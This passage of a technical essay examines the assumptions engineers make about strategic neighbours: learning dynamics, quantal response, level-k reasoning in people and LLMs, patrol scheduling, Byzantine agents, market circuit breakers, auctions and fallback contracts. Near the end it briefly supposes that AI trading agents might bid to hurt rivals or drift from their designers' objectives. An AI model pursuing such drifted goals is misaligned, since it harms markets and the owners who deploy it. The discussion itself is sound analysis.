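| One optimistically, one plainly, in steps of 0.1 | +0.005% | about 27,000 |
| Both optimistically, in steps of 0.1 | −0.5% | never |

A contract could assume the players stay within 0.101 of equilibrium, but only if it also specifies the learning rule both players use. Even a long test might not reveal that one player had the wrong rule. Few markets are zero-sum anyway, since buyers and sellers usually both gain from trade. The barrier that Soleymani and colleagues found also applies to optimistic methods in zero-sum games with less convenient payoffs.

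**No-regret learning**, which in the long run does at least as well on average as any single fixed action, works in every finite game but gives a weaker result. When every agent learns this way, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A probability distribution over joint actions s is one of these if, for every agent i and every fixed action a,

E[uᵢ(s)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)].

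The left side is agent i's average payoff, and the right side is the average payoff it would have earned by always playing action a while the other agents played as they did. The inequality is the no-regret condition applied to the record of play.

No-regret learning limits how often only one liquidity provider stays in the market. In the long run, 2 × P(both stay) must be at least 3 × P(A stays alone), or A would do better by always withdrawing. Similarly, 3 × P(both withdraw) must be at least 2 × P(B stays alone), or A would do better by always staying. Together with the matching conditions for B, these mean that exactly one provider stays on at most 48% of days. But both providers withdrawing every day also satisfies every condition, so a contract can't rely on no-regret learning to keep anyone in the market.

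With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard no-regret method needs about 11,500 rounds to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01. That still permits a total regret of 115, so the agent could earn 0 for 115 rounds in a row when a fixed action would have earned 1 each time. A contract that limits average cost could still hold through such a run, but one that limits a tank level could not, because the limit applies in every round.

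No-regret learning doesn't rule out learned collusion either. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work that limits it with a stricter condition, no swap regret. An agent meets this condition if it couldn't gain by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. When all agents meet it, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which is smaller than the set no-regret learning allows. Efficient methods achieve this when each agent has a short list of actions. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when agents have many more options, such as all the ways to divide a budget among many goods, finding a correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

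A strategic neighbour can also exploit learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) considers two independent learners facing an optimiser who plans around their learning. If efficient learning methods could keep the optimiser's average payoff close to a benchmark based on coarse correlated equilibria in every three-player game, they would give a fast randomised algorithm for computing accurate approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games. Every problem in PPAD would then have a fast randomised algorithm. An engineer who connects a component to two learners and a planner should therefore not assume that the learning methods will protect the learners, unless the particular game gives a reason to.

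## Bounded rationality as an assumption

In equilibrium, every agent plays a best response, but learning often fails to bring agents to equilibrium. Engineers can make a weaker assumption, bounded rationality, under which neighbours pursue their goals but make errors, reason only a few steps ahead or have limited computing power. Anyone who bases a contract on this assumption has to state how large the errors are or how deep the reasoning goes, and the guarantee may depend on that number.

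### Almost the best response

In the approximate equilibria of the previous section, also called ε-equilibria, every agent i and every action a satisfy

E[uᵢ(s)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] − ε.

The condition limits how much payoff agents lose, but they can lose very little and still behave quite differently from any exact equilibrium. For example, the two liquidity providers earn 2 each if both stay in the market, while a provider that stays alone loses 3 and one that withdraws earns 0. Suppose each stays with the same probability p, so staying is worth 5p − 3 on average. If p is above 0.6, a provider gives up payoff whenever it withdraws, and its average loss, (1 − p)(5p − 3), is at most 0.2. If p is below 0.6, it gives up payoff whenever it stays, and its average loss, p(3 − 5p), is at most 0.45.

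With ε = 0.45, less than a tenth of the range of payoffs, every p from 0 to 1 is therefore an ε-equilibrium. The selling program needs at least one provider in the market each day, and its engineers would learn almost nothing from this assumption. It does exclude some lopsided behaviour, such as A always staying while B always withdraws, because A could gain 3 by withdrawing.

An ε-equilibrium is more useful when the guarantee concerns payoffs. For example, the bound on total delay for programs that share servers loosened only slightly when the programs made small errors.

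### Mistakes that get rarer as they cost more

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995. An agent may choose any action, but it chooses better ones more often. In the usual "logit" version, agent i chooses action j with probability

pᵢⱼ = exp(λūᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λūᵢₖ),

where ūᵢⱼ is the action's expected payoff given how the other agents really behave, errors included. With λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. The model has spread well beyond economics, and *EvoQRE* (2026) uses it to simulate drivers in safety-critical traffic.

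For the liquidity providers the formula becomes p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5p − 3))), and its solutions are:

| λ | Chance that each provider stays | Days with at least one provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 6% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.3%, 67% or 98% | 0.5%, 89% or 99.95% |

Neighbours can become less safe as they become more rational. Providers that toss coins keep the market open on 75% of days, but at λ = 1 the risk of being left alone deters each of them, and the market is open on only 12%. The two better solutions appear at a λ of about 1.38. A guarantee that the market is open on 85% of days is false for every smaller λ, and for larger values its truth depends on which solution the providers reach. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) analyses jumps of this kind, in which solutions appear or vanish as the noise changes.

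*Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes a way to choose among the solutions. A theorist can follow the one continuous branch that runs from random choice at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows, and predict that equilibrium. For the providers, the branch leads to both withdrawing.

Even the best solution does not rule out an empty market. At λ = 2, it leaves the market empty on about one day in 2,000, so the chance of at least one empty day in 1,000 independent days is 39%.

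λ is hard to estimate because it multiplies payoffs and so depends on their units. Restating the payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides λ by 100. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that λ = 1.05 gave the best fit to one set of laboratory games, but this doesn't show whether the providers' λ is above or below 1.38.

The result can also depend on how the modeller lists the options. At λ = 1.5, there is a solution in which each provider stays 91% of the time. That solution disappears if the modeller lists "cancel all orders" and "log off" as separate ways to withdraw with the same payoff.

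### What evidence could refute quantal response

The logit formula comes from a model in which the agent adds a random error to each action's payoff and picks the action with the highest total. The errors average zero, and the logit version also assumes that they are independent and follow one particular distribution.

Fitted curves often match experiments well, but *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that a good fit may mean little. If modellers can choose the distribution of errors freely, quantal response can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. This remains true if the errors must be independent across actions or must all have the same distribution, but not if both are required.

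*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example in which an agent's errors average zero but it usually picks the worse option. One option pays 1 and the other pays 2. The error on the first option is +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%, and the second option has no error. The agent then picks the first option 90% of the time. An engineer who assumes only that a neighbour's errors average zero therefore can't rule out any behaviour by that neighbour.

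Goeree and colleagues had seen an earlier version of the proof. They accepted the point and responded by restricting the model. In a "regular" quantal response equilibrium, every action has a positive probability, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out their own example.

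These conditions may exclude very little in some games. In the game between two liquidity providers, each does better by staying only if the other stays more than 60% of the time. If both stay with the same probability, the conditions exclude probabilities from 50% to 60% and allow nearly all others. Fixing the logit formula but leaving λ free excludes almost nothing more. Haile and colleagues warn that the logit version may exclude little in symmetric games where each player has two actions, though it can be very restrictive in larger games.

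The model is easier to refute when the same errors must explain several related games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tried this with variations on matching pennies. The test rejected quantal response equilibrium for the players' combined data but could not reject quantal response for over half of the individual players. The practical lesson for a contract is to fix λ, or a range for it, before looking at the game in question.

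The model's supporters have also proposed a version that predicts a set of behaviours instead of a single point (Goeree, Holt and colleagues, *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*). This is closer to what a contract needs, because engineers can try to prove the guarantee for every behaviour in the set.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-k models limit how far an agent thinks ahead. A level-0 agent doesn't reason about others at all, and every higher level plays a best response to the level below:

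a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes the related cognitive hierarchy model, in which an agent responds to a mixture of all the levels below its own.

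Assuming a limit on agents' depth of reasoning can tell us little about what they will do. If a level-0 liquidity provider stays half the time, every higher level withdraws, but if it stays 70% of the time, every higher level stays. The prediction depends entirely on how we assume level 0, an imaginary agent that doesn't reason, behaves, and is the same for every level above it.

Depth of reasoning does matter in matching pennies, but a limit on it may not help there either. Suppose a level 0 player shows heads. The player who wants the coins to differ then shows tails at levels 1 and 2 and heads at levels 3 and 4. Assuming that this player reasons at most three levels deep therefore leaves both heads and tails possible.

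### Patrols designed for imperfect attackers

Security scheduling provides the best practical record of such assumptions. Researchers model it as a Stackelberg game, in which a defender commits to a randomised schedule and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, give a small example of such a game, with the leader's payoff first:

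| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose the leader plays a with probability x. The follower prefers d if x is below 2/3, and the leader then earns 3 + x. The best schedule in theory is x = 2/3, where the follower is indifferent and the leader earns 3.67 if the follower plays d. But the slightest error could lead the follower to play c, which would earn the leader only 1.67. At x = 1/2, the follower loses 0.5 by playing c, so the leader earns 3.5 unless the follower makes an error of at least 0.5.

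Pita and colleagues' algorithm, COBRA, makes this trade automatically. It assumes that the attacker chooses some target within ε of the best one, then finds the schedule with the highest worst-case result over those targets. If ε is large enough to include every target, COBRA finds the ordinary worst-case schedule. In the small game, that means always playing a and earning at least 2.

COBRA also allows for attackers who have seen little of the schedule. Psychologists have found that people start by treating all possibilities as equally likely and are slow to give this up. COBRA therefore assumes that an attacker perceives the probability xᵢ of the defender's i-th option as α/n + (1 − α)xᵢ, where n is the number of options and α is larger for attackers who have observed less.

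In the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games in which they tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while three guards protected them. The doors represented the eight terminals at Los Angeles International Airport, where an algorithm called DOBSS, which assumes perfectly rational attackers, had scheduled security since 2007. Pita and colleagues used four sets of rewards. For one of them, the results were:

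| Schedule | Guards' predicted reward | Plays in which the chosen door gave the guards at least that |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS (perfectly rational attacker) | 0.39 | 8–20% |
| COBRA, allowing for errors only | −0.36 | 65–70% |
| COBRA, also with a fixed allowance for poor observation | −0.30 | 88–95% |
| Worst case | −1.63 | 100% |

The ranges cover different amounts of observation. COBRA's predictions were much more reliable than DOBSS's, but when the assumption allowed only for errors, people in about a third of plays still chose doors it had excluded. That failure rate is acceptable if the aim is to improve the guards' average score, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee. When players knew the exact schedule, the guards averaged −0.33 with the third schedule in the table, up from −2.19 with DOBSS.

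The improvement depended on the settings, which Pita and colleagues chose partly by hand. They set ε to 2.5 because this left the attacker with three or four plausible doors out of eight. With another set of rewards, DOBSS did significantly better than COBRA against players who knew the schedule, but COBRA did better in a further trial with a different α.

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested schedules based on quantal response in a similar game, with at least 80 people playing each version. These schedules beat COBRA in five of seven reward structures and did not differ significantly from it in the other two. The paper estimated λ at 0.76 from Pita and colleagues' data and at 0.55 from its own new data. It also found that some people are drawn to the least protected door, and allowing for this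 helped in two of four further reward structures.

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a system based on quantal response, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. The system groups nearby targets into patrol areas, lists the possible patrols, and calculates how often to use each one against an attacker assumed to follow the logit formula (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*).

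Shieh and colleagues could not estimate λ from data on terrorist attacks in Boston. Coast Guard experts ruled out both random and perfectly rational attackers, which narrowed λ to between 0.5 and 4. Shieh and colleagues chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations across the same range, the resulting schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and its advantage grew when patrols were randomly disrupted. But the simulated attackers also followed the logit formula, so the simulations could not test whether real attackers do.

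The evidence from the port itself is encouraging but indirect. Before PROTECT, patrols were rare on one day of the week, a pattern an attacker could have exploited. Afterwards the pattern disappeared, and crews visited valuable targets more consistently. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved, though crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol. New York adopted the system in 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

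Shieh and colleagues modelled Boston as a zero-sum game, in which no schedule, including PROTECT's, can do better than the schedule designed for the worst case against an attacker who always finds the best target. By using PROTECT, the Coast Guard accepted a weaker worst-case guarantee in return for a better expected result against the attackers it thought likely.

### How deeply language models reason

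If the neighbours are language models, engineers can at least test them as often as they like. Many standard games are poor tests, because a model may have seen the answer in training and because different depths of reasoning can lead to the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents four games designed to avoid both problems.

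In one of these games, each player asks for 50 to 70 points and receives that amount. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24 points, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8. A player who ignores the bonuses asks for 70. A level 1 player asks for 68, a level 2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Zhang and Sarkar gave these games to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

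When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, at depths from 1 to 10, three of the models gave exactly the right response in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54% of trials, but was within one level at least 91% of the time. Its individual steps were correct, but it stopped one step early.

The models did much worse in some games when they had to work out the opponent's depth from 30 past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, the results varied widely:

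| Game | Exactly right when told the opponent's depth | Exactly right when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by making demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

An agent's depth of reasoning in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its depth in another, and one sentence about the opponent can change it. Zhang and Sarkar also describe 2026 studies in which models did much worse when researchers replaced famous games with random payoffs, or kept giving the familiar answer after changed payoffs made it wrong. A purchasing agent that looks sophisticated in a textbook game may be much less so in a real negotiation, or the other way round.

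Any upper limit on reasoning depth is likely to be short-lived. Zhang and Sarkar cite work from 2024 in which reasoning models reached about three levels in guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people. By August 2026, models were handling ten levels, the most that a newer test included. The games were different, so these results don't give a growth rate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger models reason more deeply and that, past some size, they approach equilibrium play.

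Cryptography also relies on limits to what an adversary can compute, and some of those limits have lasted for decades. Engineers can leave an enormous margin because each bit added to a secret key doubles the work of guessing it. By contrast, a model needs to calculate only one more best response to reason one level deeper, and if it can write and run a program, it may not need to do that calculation itself.

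Assumptions about an agent's minimum competence should last longer than assumptions about its maximum. As models improve, "the neighbour never misses a gain of more than ε" should become more accurate, while "the neighbour can't see more than three steps ahead" becomes less accurate. COBRA assumes a minimum, whereas a component that is safe only because its weakness is hard to find relies on a maximum. Minimum competence still needs checking in unusual situations, since a superhuman Go program lost to a trick that amateurs can answer. Engineers also have to test either kind of assumption again after every update.

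### Counting the agents that misbehave

Engineers can avoid measuring errors or depth by assuming a limit on how many agents misbehave instead of on how they do it. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may do anything, including crashing, lying or sending different messages to different agents. A classic result is that agents exchanging unsigned messages can reach agreement if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. This result assumes that the rest follow the protocol, which is doubtful if they belong to different owners who could save money by cheating.

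In 2005 Amitanand Aiyer, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues proposed a model with three kinds of agent. Byzantine agents may behave in any way, altruistic agents follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational agents depart from it when they would gain. They used the model to build a backup service in which computers store one another's files. A selfish user would like to store files on other users' computers while deleting the files those users store in return, so the protocols make cooperation the best choice for a rational user even when some others are Byzantine. The design assumes that rational users expect to benefit from staying in the service, and it counts users who collude as Byzantine.

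In 2006, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev and colleagues defined a more general concept, the (k, t)-robust equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no group of up to k agents can gain by deviating together, whatever up to t other agents do, and those t agents cannot make the rest worse off. The definition combines resilience and immunity, which Kupferman and colleagues later used in rational synthesis.

A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, which can be a weak guarantee. If one of the two liquidity providers malfunctions and withdraws, the other loses 3.

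Suppose instead that there are ten providers. Each provider that stays earns 2 if at least seven stay and loses 3 otherwise, while each that withdraws earns 0. If the plan is for everyone to stay, any three can malfunction and the other seven still earn 2 each. No group of the others can gain by leaving, so the plan is (7, 3)-robust. Everyone withdrawing is also a Nash equilibrium, but it is robust only if k + t is at most 6. For example, if three providers returned to the market by mistake, four others would gain by coordinating to return too.

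The assumption that at most three of the ten providers misbehave is much closer to an ordinary contract assumption than a value of λ is. Like the assumption that at most one of three sensors fails, it separates allowed runs from forbidden ones, so engineers can prove that the market keeps seven providers in every allowed run, not just in most of them. The proof doesn't depend on what the three want or how well they reason, so it still holds if they learn, plan or become more intelligent. Engineers can also check the assumption while the system runs, because a fourth withdrawal shows that it has failed.

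The other seven providers still need a reason to stay, so engineers must know those providers' payoffs and why each would expect the others to stay. Engineers also need evidence for the number three, because providers that share a model may fail together, like the payment checkers described earlier. If each provider malfunctions on 5% of days, more than three malfunction on about one day in 1,000 when their faults are independent, but on one day in 20 when a single fault affects all ten. An engineer choosing t should therefore allow for the failure of the largest group that shares a model or an owner.

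## Making the assumption true: rules, limits and incentives at the boundary

If an exchange's software rejects every order outside a set price range, no trade takes place outside that range. Engineers can rely on such a limit without predicting how traders will behave, just as they can rely on the width of the pipe that feeds the water tank. Where nobody can impose a limit, an operator may be able to reduce what neighbours gain from behaving badly. Failing that, engineers can monitor whether the assumption holds and plan a weaker guarantee for when it fails.

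### Limiting what can cross the boundary

A limit can prevent actions but can't compel them. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor limited to watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. Similarly, an exchange can reject orders but cannot make anyone place one. It can ensure the safety property that no share trades below $95, but not the liveness property that every seller eventually finds a buyer.

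Limits on each trader's orders or holdings can also fail because they don't limit the total across traders. Suppose an exchange caps every seller at 250 units a minute, the safe rate for the earlier selling program, where buyers withdraw 1.5 units of depth for each unit sold. Two sellers at the cap sell 500 units, which cuts depth to 1,000 − 750 = 250, so they are selling twice what buyers will take. One firm can do the same with two accounts. A cap on total sales would keep the assumption true, but the exchange would then have to decide which sellers must wait.

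US exchanges limit the price of each share with rules called Limit Up-Limit Down, which they began to apply in April 2013 in response to the flash crash. For a large company's share trading at about $100, the rules work like this:

1. The reference price is the average over the previous five minutes, here $100. It changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%.
2. No trade may take place more than 5% away from the reference price, so the share cannot trade below $95 or above $105. Smaller companies have wider bands.
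3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading carries on if buyers take, or sellers cancel, every offer at that price in time.
4. Otherwise, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes, and its main exchange reopens it with an auction.

Because the bands follow the price, they limit how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that falls 4% every five minutes stays only 2% or 3% below its reference price, so it can lose 22% in half an hour without triggering a trading pause. An engineer could therefore assume that the price won't drop 20% in a second, but not that it won't drop that much over a morning.

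Pauses can also cause trouble in neighbouring markets. On 24 August 2015, a morning of heavy selling, SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. But many of those shares were paused or had not yet opened, so arbitrageurs could not value the funds reliably, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The rule kept every trade inside its band, but it made another assumption false, namely that a fund's price tracks the value of its holdings.

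### China's four-day circuit breaker

On 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer, Chinese regulators introduced a rule for halting the whole share market. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, all share trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market would close for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. Trading halted for 15 minutes, and within about seven minutes of resuming, the index was down 7%. On 7 January it was down 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:59, so the market closed for the day after about 14 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It denied that the halts were the main cause of the falls but acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders sell early because the index is approaching the threshold.

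In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain this effect through the behaviour of rational investors rather than panic. The investors in their model know the threshold and can normally trade at any moment. Some are willing to hold a lot of the stock because they can sell a little whenever the price falls. A halt would stop them from selling, so they have to reduce their holdings before it starts, and the only buyers are investors who value the stock less. The price therefore falls lower and moves more sharply than it would without the rule, and both effects make a halt more likely.

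As a rough example, suppose the price is 95, trading halts at 93, and bad news justifies a fall of 0.9. Without the halt rule, the price would fall to 94.1 and stay there. Now suppose that near the threshold, each fall of 1 prompts worried holders to sell enough to lower the price by another 0.6. The total fall would be 0.9/(1 − 0.6) = 2.25, more than twice what the news justifies, so the price would reach 93 and trading would stop.

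The two days in China fit the model but can't confirm it. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. American experience has also been better. The US market halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the day at 20%. The index reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020 but never the second, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading. One plausible reason is that the American thresholds are further apart. After a first halt, Chinese traders were 2 percentage points from being locked in until the next day, while American traders were 6 points from another 15-minute break.

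An engineer therefore needs to model the halt as part of the system. Data from before the rule existed would understate how fast buyers leave just before a halt, which may be when the component depends on them.

### Making good behaviour the best choice

In the earlier game between two liquidity providers, a provider that withdraws earns 0. Suppose the exchange introduces a fine of 4 for withdrawing. A provider that withdraws then loses 4 whatever its rival does, while one that stays earns 2 if its rival stays and loses 3 if its rival withdraws. Staying is now a dominant strategy, so the engineer no longer has to work out which equilibrium the providers will choose, whether they will learn it, or how deeply they reason about each other.

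The fine works only on providers that have agreed to it, and a firm that fears being the only one left may not sign up. Firms may also follow the wording of the rule but not its purpose, as market makers did in 2010 with stub quotes, which US regulators banned later that year.

Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Its classic example is the sealed-bid auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder. Bidding 90 instead of 100 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 90 and 100, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 110 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 100 and 110, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding 100 is therefore best whatever the others do.

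People don't always see this. In experiments that John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin published in 1987, prices in these auctions averaged 11% above what honest bidding would have produced. Participants did much better when the price rose in public and they only had to decide when to drop out. Shengwu Li offers an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). While the price is below 100, a bidder who stays in and plans to leave at 100 can't lose money, whereas leaving now earns exactly 0. Bidders can choose correctly without reasoning through the cases, so this version suits neighbours with bounded rationality.

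Honest bidding is a dominant strategy only for a bidder acting alone. If three bidders value the item at 100, 90 and 40, honest bidding gives a price of 90 and leaves the winner a profit of 10. If the second bidder agrees to stay out, the price falls to 40, and the top two bidders have a profit of 60 to share. A verified selling program that relied on a price of at least 80 would then fail, even though the auction followed its rules.

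The result also assumes that bidders care only about the item and the price they pay for it. A firm that values the item at 90 but wants to weaken a rival might bid 99, so that the rival pays 99 instead of 90. An AI agent instructed to protect its owner's market share could have the same motive. The designer would have to know about that goal to write rules that account for it.

Some tasks have no such mechanism. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when voters may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, a deterministic voting rule can always make honesty the best strategy only if it lets a single voter decide.

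### Taking away the reward for speed

Changing when trades happen can also change incentives. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that this lets traders profit from being slightly faster than everyone else, at the expense of ordinary investors.

Suppose five equally fast firms watch the same market, and one of them is offering to sell at 100 when public news raises the value to 101. That firm tries to cancel its offer while the other four try to buy. Each firm's message is equally likely to arrive first, so the offer fills at the old price 80% of the time. The firm charges all its customers more to cover such losses. Any one of the five would benefit from being faster, but if all of them buy faster equipment, the odds stay the same.

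Budish and colleagues looked for these races in trading of the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the flash crash, and a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, competition shortened the typical profit opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed.

They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the rest gains from its speed only if news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds, or 0.1%, of the interval. If several firms want to buy an offer that has become too cheap, they have to outbid one another, so most of the gain goes to the seller instead of the fastest buyer.

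Later data support the diagnosis. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade, which showed who lost each race. They found about one race per minute in each large share, and these races accounted for roughly 20% of trading volume. They estimated that changing the market's design to end the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

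A batch auction removes a reason for other traders to react within microseconds, which gives a slower component time to measure the market before its next order. This benefit shrinks if other exchanges keep trading continuously, because fast firms can watch those prices and send their orders just before each auction closes. A batch auction also doesn't make honest bidding a dominant strategy, since a large trader can still move the common price in its favour by asking for less than it wants. The auction does nothing to keep buyers in the market either. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

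### Contracts with a planned fallback

Both methods need someone with authority over the neighbours. An engineer without that authority can still decide in advance what the component will do when an assumption fails, which an ordinary contract leaves open. *Contracts of Reactivity* (Phan-Minh and Murray, 2019) gives the example of a garage where robots park customers' cars. The contract assumes that the robots work at a certain speed and guarantees a maximum wait. If one car runs out of fuel and delays its robot, the contract allows the other robots to abandon their work.

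Their reactive contracts list several assumptions, several guarantees and the orders in which one assumption may replace another. Suppose A₁ describes normal service and A₂ a broken-down car, with guarantees G₁ and G₂. The robots must provide G₁ while A₁ holds, and G₂ from the step at which A₂ replaces it. The assumptions have to be "initially disjoint", meaning that the first step under one can never look like the first step under another, so that step always identifies which guarantee the component must provide.

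Working out the pairs by hand would be slow, so Phan-Minh and Murray used a synthesis tool for two simulated robots that move crates between three islands. A bridge and two buttons could fail. The tool checked 72 situations against seven duties in about 40 minutes on a laptop, and grouping the results left nine situations to plan for. The robots could also prepare for a failure in advance. They never stood on the home island at the same time, so that they could still perform every duty if one of the buttons broke.

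Unlike a broken button, a strategic neighbour can choose when to misbehave. It could look for a sequence of changes that the designers left off their list, in which case the contract again requires nothing of the component. It could also behave normally for the first few steps of an attack, so that the component keeps following the wrong guarantee.

Sometimes the violation is a matter of degree. *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation*, by Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, adds a "weakening operator" ω to the contract, making it a triple (A, G, ω). If the environment violates the assumption by an amount d, the component may fall short of its guarantee by at most ω(d). When ω(d) is 0, the component must still meet its guarantee in full, and when ω(d) is infinite, the contract is the same as an ordinary one.

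Their example is a cruise control that follows the car in front. It assumes that data about that car arrive within 100 milliseconds, and it guarantees that a collision is always at least 3 seconds away and that the gap keeps returning to 20 metres or less. When the delay rises to 500 milliseconds, the violation is 400 milliseconds, and the software calculates a slip of 2 metres. The car then keeps a gap of 22 metres, which preserves the 3 seconds. The calculation assumes that the car in front has been braking as hard as it can since the last message.

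In a driving simulator, the cruise control without this adaptation had one crash and one near miss as the delay increased, and the adapted version avoided both. But the calculation failed more often at longer delays, when the driver most needed the protection, and after a failure the car went back to its usual 20 metres. Kang and colleagues list malicious attacks among the possible causes of a violation, but they tested only network delay.

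### Who gains when the fallback starts

Consider the lending program in the earlier USDe example, whose customer pledged 1,000 tokens for an $800 loan. Suppose the engineers add a second price source and write an adaptive contract:

- **Assumption:** the two sources agree to within 5%.
- **Guarantee:** the program sells the tokens within one minute of their value falling below $880.
- **Weakening:** if the sources disagree by more than 5%, the program may wait for up to 60 minutes.

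This contract might have helped customers in October 2025, when the token crashed on Binance but not elsewhere. If the price instead falls to 85 cents everywhere, the program sells for $850, repays the $800 and returns $50 to the customer.

The customer would rather wait. Suppose that in an hour the price is equally likely to be $1 or 70 cents. At $1, the customer has $200 left after repaying the loan. At 70 cents, the customer walks away with nothing and the lender loses $100. On average, waiting is worth $100 to the customer and costs the lender $50. The customer can therefore justify spending up to $50 to make the two sources disagree, perhaps by trading on the thinner market. If 1,000 customers are in the same position, together they can justify spending up to $50,000 on a single distortion that would help them all.

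Selling immediately at the lower of the two prices would not solve the problem. Then a bargain hunter could push one price down and buy the collateral cheaply. Whatever the fallback is, the engineer should check for every neighbour i that

uᵢ(fallback) − cᵢ ≤ uᵢ(normal),

where cᵢ is the cost of triggering the fallback and the other two terms are the neighbour's payoffs with and without it. For the customer this means 100 − c ≤ 50. A price source that costs more to distort raises c. A fee for waiting lowers the first term, but the timing of the fee matters. If the lender collects it at the start, $50 is enough. If the lender adds it to the debt, the fee has to be $100, because half the time the customer walks away without paying. Honest customers would pay the same fee whenever the sources disagreed by accident.

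A fallback deters agents from triggering it if it leaves them worse off, just as the two shops deter undercutting by punishing it with low prices. Finding such a fallback requires knowing the neighbours' goals, and monitoring was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Without it, the engineer must prove that the system stays safe even if someone repeatedly triggers the fallback at the worst possible moments.

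### Market-wide limits for AI agents

Regulators have begun to consider such controls for AI. In her speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She presented both as questions for research, but Seers (2026) described the speech as a departure from the Bank of England's years of insisting that existing rules were sufficient.

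China's experience is relevant to the first idea. In Chen and colleagues' model, traders know the threshold and plan around it, which capable AI agents might do more consistently than people. Switching off agents that are also the main buyers would remove liquidity just as others want to sell. A five-second pause in the futures market did help in 2010, when buyers returned after it, but few of them could have predicted the pause. Keeping the threshold secret might prevent a rush towards a particular price, although traders could then start leaving at the first sign of trouble.

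Putting public goals into an agent's objective would work more like the fine on liquidity providers. But a firm whose agent keeps buying in a crash may lose money to a firm whose agent leaves, so each owner has a reason to weaken the goal. Breeden also warned that agents' objectives might drift from what their designers intended.

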